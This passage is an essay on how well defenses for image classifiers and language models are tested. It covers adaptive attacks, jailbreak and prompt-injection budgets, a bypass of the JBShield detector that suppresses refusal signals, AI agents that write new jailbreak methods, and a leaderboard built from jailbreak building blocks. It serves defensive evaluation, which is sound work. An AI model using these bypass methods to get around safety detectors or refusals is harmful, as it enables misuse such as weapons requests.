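Several checks in the guidance's checklist take almost no effort. When the attacker may change an image a great deal, accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing. An attack with many steps should beat an attack with one step, and doubling the number of steps shouldn't make it stronger. The first of these checks would have exposed the faulty test of Sabre.

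Carlini and colleagues call the checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defense could meet every item, while the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, among the strongest defenses known, doesn't meet them all. They also asked authors not to follow the list mechanically, but some did. An updated version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers many of the items in a single line. Its answer to the item on accuracy without an attack is "We reported." For the threat model, it lists things the defense doesn't contain, such as a detector, but doesn't say what the attacker can do. The defense may be good, but a reviewer can't tell from these answers how hard anyone tried to break it.

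### Thirteen defenses and their authors' attacks

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose thirteen recent defenses from three leading machine-learning conferences. All were meant to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. They estimated that the share of defenses tested against adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They give no exact count for the thirteen, but at most eleven were tested this way, because they describe two of the papers as having no adaptive test and a third as having no explicit one.

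The team got past all thirteen defenses using only techniques other researchers had already published. These are some of the results on small color photographs. The limit on pixel changes was different for some defenses.

| Defense | Accuracy under the authors' attack | Accuracy under the new attack | What the authors' attack lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.2% | A gradient averaged over many nearby images |
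| Ensemble Diversity | 48% | 0% | Enough steps |
| Error Correcting Codes | 57% | Under 5% | A numerically stable gradient |
| Mixup Inference | 57% | 44% | Averaging over the defense's randomness at every step |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | The same averaging |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | 55% | 37% | The right goal |

Ensemble Diversity had appeared to work simply because the attacks used to test it were too weak. The defense trains several models to differ in their wrong answers, so that an image that fools one is less likely to fool the others. The original evaluation included several well-known attacks, but the main ones ran for only 10 steps. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250. Three attempts per image brought it to 7%, and a different kind of attack reduced it to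 zero.

The last defense in the table is a harder case, because its authors seemed to have done everything right, and the team at first expected it to survive. It trains one detector for each kind of object. Let *h*ᵢ(*x*) be the score that detector *i* gives to image *x*. The version in the table answers with the highest-scoring kind, and rejects the image if even that score is low. If the correct answer is *y*, the authors' attack looked for a small change to the image that maximizes

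max over *i* ≠ *y* of *h*ᵢ(*x*).

This raises the best wrong score, but it may raise the correct score just as much, and then the answer stays the same. The new attack picks one wrong answer *t* at a time and maximizes

*h*ₜ(*x*) − max over *i* ≠ *t* of *h*ᵢ(*x*)

until *t* has the highest score, then raises *h*ₜ further so that the defense doesn't reject the image. The authors had adapted their attack to the defense, but an attack could do very well by their formula without fooling anything.

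Three of the six defenses in the table had lower final accuracy than adversarial training achieves alone. Mixup Inference added about one percentage point to the accuracy of the model it was supposed to protect. Error Correcting Codes had a warning sign much like Sabre's, nearly 40% accuracy at a limit where an attacker can turn any image gray. The paper had cited the graph showing this figure as evidence that the defense was robust.

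Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier attack papers are partly why so many competent researchers tested their own defenses poorly. Those papers described only the final, successful attack and not the failed attempts before it, so readers copied the attack without learning how to find one. The team therefore published its own false starts too. Incentives probably matter as well, because researchers can publish a defense when their own attack on it fails, which gives them less reason than a critic to try again.

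The team chose each of the thirteen defenses to illustrate a different idea, so they aren't a random sample and the results don't give a failure rate. But the team reported on every defense it had initially selected, and the developers of twelve replied and confirmed the results.

The invented example in the first section shows why the quality of the attack matters. The adaptive test passed only 5% of the defenses that don't work. If authors used weaker attacks and 40% of those defenses passed, 36 useless defenses would get through along with 9.5 working ones. Only 21% of the published defenses would then work, compared with 15% under the static test.

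Expecting adaptive attacks has probably still done some good. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits this higher standard with greatly reducing the number of weak defenses that attract attention. The standard hasn't produced many strong defenses, though. According to Zhang and colleagues, no current defense for images is at once practical for large models, provably sound, and robust against the range of attacks that deployed systems face.

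### Four rounds or 800 tries

Researchers who defend AI agents now often test against adaptive attacks too, but the effort behind an "adaptive" attack can vary widely. *APEX* (2026), which describes a defense for tool-using agents, optimizes a separate attack against every defense it compares, which is fair to all of them. But in one of its three settings, the attacker produces one candidate per round for at most four rounds. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* allows ten rounds. It also finds that earlier tests of web agent defenses were limited. One used a single fixed instruction aimed at the defense, and another didn't consider attacks tailored to the defense.

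*RATION* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may access, tests its own defense more rigorously than the competing ones. The attacker gets a description of the defense and up to 200 runs of the agent per task. The competing defenses faced only attacks that were not optimized against them, and the paper acknowledges that this may make those defenses look stronger than they are.

For comparison, Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 tries, and against Meta SecAlign their search typically needed 37 to find its first success. If every try had the same independent chance of success and half of all searches succeeded within 37 tries, the share that succeeded within *K* tries would be 1 − 0.5^(*K*/37). That is 7% for four tries, 17% for ten and 98% for 200. Rounds in different papers aren't strictly comparable, because some attackers learn more from each one. In the web benchmark, for example,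 the attacker can read a defense's explanation of its decision. Still, a defense may survive four rounds only because the attacker had to stop.

### What conferences ask for

The main security conferences don't seem to formally require adaptive attacks. USENIX Security's 2027 guidance for machine-learning papers requires a threat model that covers the attackers, the parts of the system they can reach, and how general and practical the attack is. It doesn't mention adaptive attacks. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy published the Sabre paper a year before its 2025 call for papers, which has detailed rules on ethics, conflicts of interest and page limits, but none on how to test a defense.

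The IEEE conference publishes a short review with each accepted paper, which lists the committee's reasons for accepting it and any remaining concerns. The authors can add a reply. The review can warn readers about a weak test, but only if a reviewer noticed the weakness, and it can't cover later attacks.

Researchers could easily satisfy a rule requiring an adaptive attack by running a poor one, as the thirteen defenses show. A requirement to supply working code is easier to enforce and lets others attack the defense themselves. USENIX Security expects authors to make their code and data available when they submit, or to explain why they can't (*Announcement and Call for Papers*, 2026). Reviewers use this material in their evaluation, and if the paper is accepted, the authors have to keep it public.

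Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) found how much such a rule is needed while collecting defenses for their benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*. They started from almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large online archive over ten years and narrowed them down to 211 diverse image defenses with public code. They spent a few hours on each but could get the code for only 46 to run. The rest usually failed because of outdated software or missing instructions. Those defenses may be sound, but an outsider would have to rebuild them to check.

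Outsiders also need somewhere to publish what they find. USENIX Security invites replication papers that "verify, refute, or refine" earlier results. In 2025 Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a "Refutations and Critiques" track, which would go further by making criticism a regular part of a conference. Either would help someone who has broken only one defense, but readers of the original paper might still never see the refutation.

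### Who should run the attack?

The JBShield paper reported that an adaptive attack on its defense had a success rate of 0%. JBShield flags a prompt only if it finds two signals in the model's internal activity, one for harmful content and one for a jailbreak. The paper's attack tried to weaken the first signal and strengthen the second. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar pushed the first signal below its threshold and left the second alone, which was enough to avoid detection because JBShield needs both. Their attack also suppressed the model's tendency to refuse.

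They then built a new defense and attacked that too. Earlier research had linked refusals to a particular direction in a model's activations. The new defense measures how closely the activations point in that direction at several layers of the model and several positions in the text, which gives each prompt a "fingerprint" *x* of 15 numbers. It then calculates how unusual the fingerprint is with

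*d*² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ),

where μ is the average fingerprint of known prompts and Σ describes how their 15 numbers normally vary together. A large *d* means that the prompt resembles neither ordinary requests nor plainly harmful ones. This separated their earlier attack from other prompts almost perfectly.

Derya and Sunar then designed an attack by someone who knows everything about the new defense, a step many defense papers would have skipped. The best version of the attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computing as before. They argue that the defense is hard to beat because an attacker has to suppress refusal and keep the fingerprint normal at the same time, and these goals conflict. They don't claim that a fingerprint with more numbers must be harder to fake, because other researchers had already beaten detectors that use thousands of numbers.

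This is good practice, and more authors should copy it. But the 7% still comes from people with an interest in a low number. They also considered only attacks that add odd-looking text, as GCG does, so an attack in ordinary language might do better.

Unlike a defense's developers, outside attackers who are paid only when they succeed have an incentive to break it. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, people found successful attacks that the team's programs had missed. When nobody wins the prize, the result is harder to interpret unless the organizers report how many people tried and for how long.

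### AI agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no automated tool would be able to test defenses comprehensively. They had good evidence at the time. AutoAttack, the leading tool, had been tried on four of the thirteen defenses they studied, and it only partly broke two that they broke completely. But AutoAttack runs a fixed set of attacks, while an AI agent can read a defense's paper and code and write a new attack.

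The AutoAdvExBench benchmark tests whether AI agents can break defenses against adversarial examples. It contains 51 implementations of real defenses, from the 46 papers whose code would run, and 24 simplified versions written for teaching. In March 2025, the best agent on the real defenses broke 21% of them. Another agent broke 75% of the teaching versions but only 13% of the real ones, so messy research code was a serious obstacle. Models have become far better at programming since then.

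Two 2026 papers suggest how far such agents have come, though neither used this benchmark. In *Claudini*, agents developed new attack methods by writing and testing code on their own. Against an open model that OpenAI built to screen requests, the best of these methods succeeded on up to 80% of new requests about weapons of mass destruction, compared with at most 50% for existing methods. Across tests of jailbreaks and prompt injection, the agents' methods beat more than 30 existing ones. In *AutoRISE*, an agent rewrote the program that generates jailbreaks instead of rewording individual prompts. Its success rate on standard models was 17 percentage points higher than the best competing method's, for $116 in model fees.

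*Claudini* recommends making this kind of automated research the minimum for testing a defense. That seems right, as long as people treat it as a minimum. A successful attack by an agent is as damaging as one by a person, but an unsuccessful one proves much less. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. Authors could run the agent, adjust the defense and repeat until the agent fails.

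A conference could prevent this by running the agent on submitted code itself, with the same budget for each paper. Authors wouldn't see the attacks before the decision, so they couldn't tune their defense to them. Reviewers would also get results they could compare across submissions, which they don't have now. Someone would still need to check the successful attacks, since agents can exploit errors in a test as well as weaknesses in a defense.

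### A minimum standard for deployed models

Companies that deploy AI models have no common test either. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organization GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them between models. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI proposed a minimum standard for safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

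In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as fictional settings, false claims of authority and encoded text, most of them based on public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 put together by an experienced tester. They tried each combination separately in five areas, with 8 harmful requests per area in the first round, 24 in the second and 72 in the third. They dropped a combination from an area if it succeeded on less than half of the requests in either of the first two rounds. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one area.

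| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the tester | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The low scores are convincing. More than three-quarters of the tester's combinations worked on Grok 4.5, although the tester hadn't tailored them to any model. In a check of 600 responses, the automated judges missed about 24% of the real successes and wrongly counted only 2% of the failures, so the true numbers may well be higher. (The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.)

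The zeros are much less informative. By the same calculation as for the email filter in the last section, no successes among 1,000 random combinations means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of all combinations are universal jailbreaks. There could still be almost 300,000 among the 100 million.

These attacks are also static. Timm and colleagues left out methods that search against the live model because running them on so many combinations would cost too much, though they note that such methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models. FAR.AI acknowledges this limitation in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

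FAR.AI treats only a failure on a static test as conclusive. Used this way, the test is quite valuable, because a model that fails it can't be secure against a more determined attacker. The test is also the same for every company, and the companies don't run it themselves.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could buy only AI systems that meet the standard. This would pressure the weakest companies, but also give every company a reason to train against these 67 building blocks and advertise a pass as proof of security. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard regularly and could add the adaptive attacks in a later version. It should do so before any government relies on the standard, because two of the four models already get a perfect score.

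### Can small teams afford it?

Stricter testing could shut out small teams that lack the computing power or experience to attack their own work properly. Training one version of ME-Net against attacks, for example, would have taken about ten years of processor time, so even Tramèr and colleagues left that version out. And few university groups can organize a contest with hundreds of participants.

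But many of the failures in 2020 were easy to fix. The attack on Ensemble Diversity needed 250 steps instead of 10, and the attack on Mixup Inference needed a different way of averaging. The new attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. Agents should also reduce the need for experience. If an automated search costs about as much as the one in *AutoRISE*, a conference could test 100 defenses for less than $12,000.

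Skipping the test also leaves the work to whoever later relies on the defense or wants to check it. According to Carlini and colleagues, the team that examined the ICLR 2018 defenses spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them. Working code for all of them could have saved the team about five-sixths of its total time. Releasing existing code takes far less work than rebuilding a defense.

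A team that can't afford a strong attack can still publish if it claims less, as the papers on *RAISED* and *AlcaTRAz* did. Reviewers could accept papers like these with a modest test and require an expensive one only when the authors claim their defense will stop a determined attacker.
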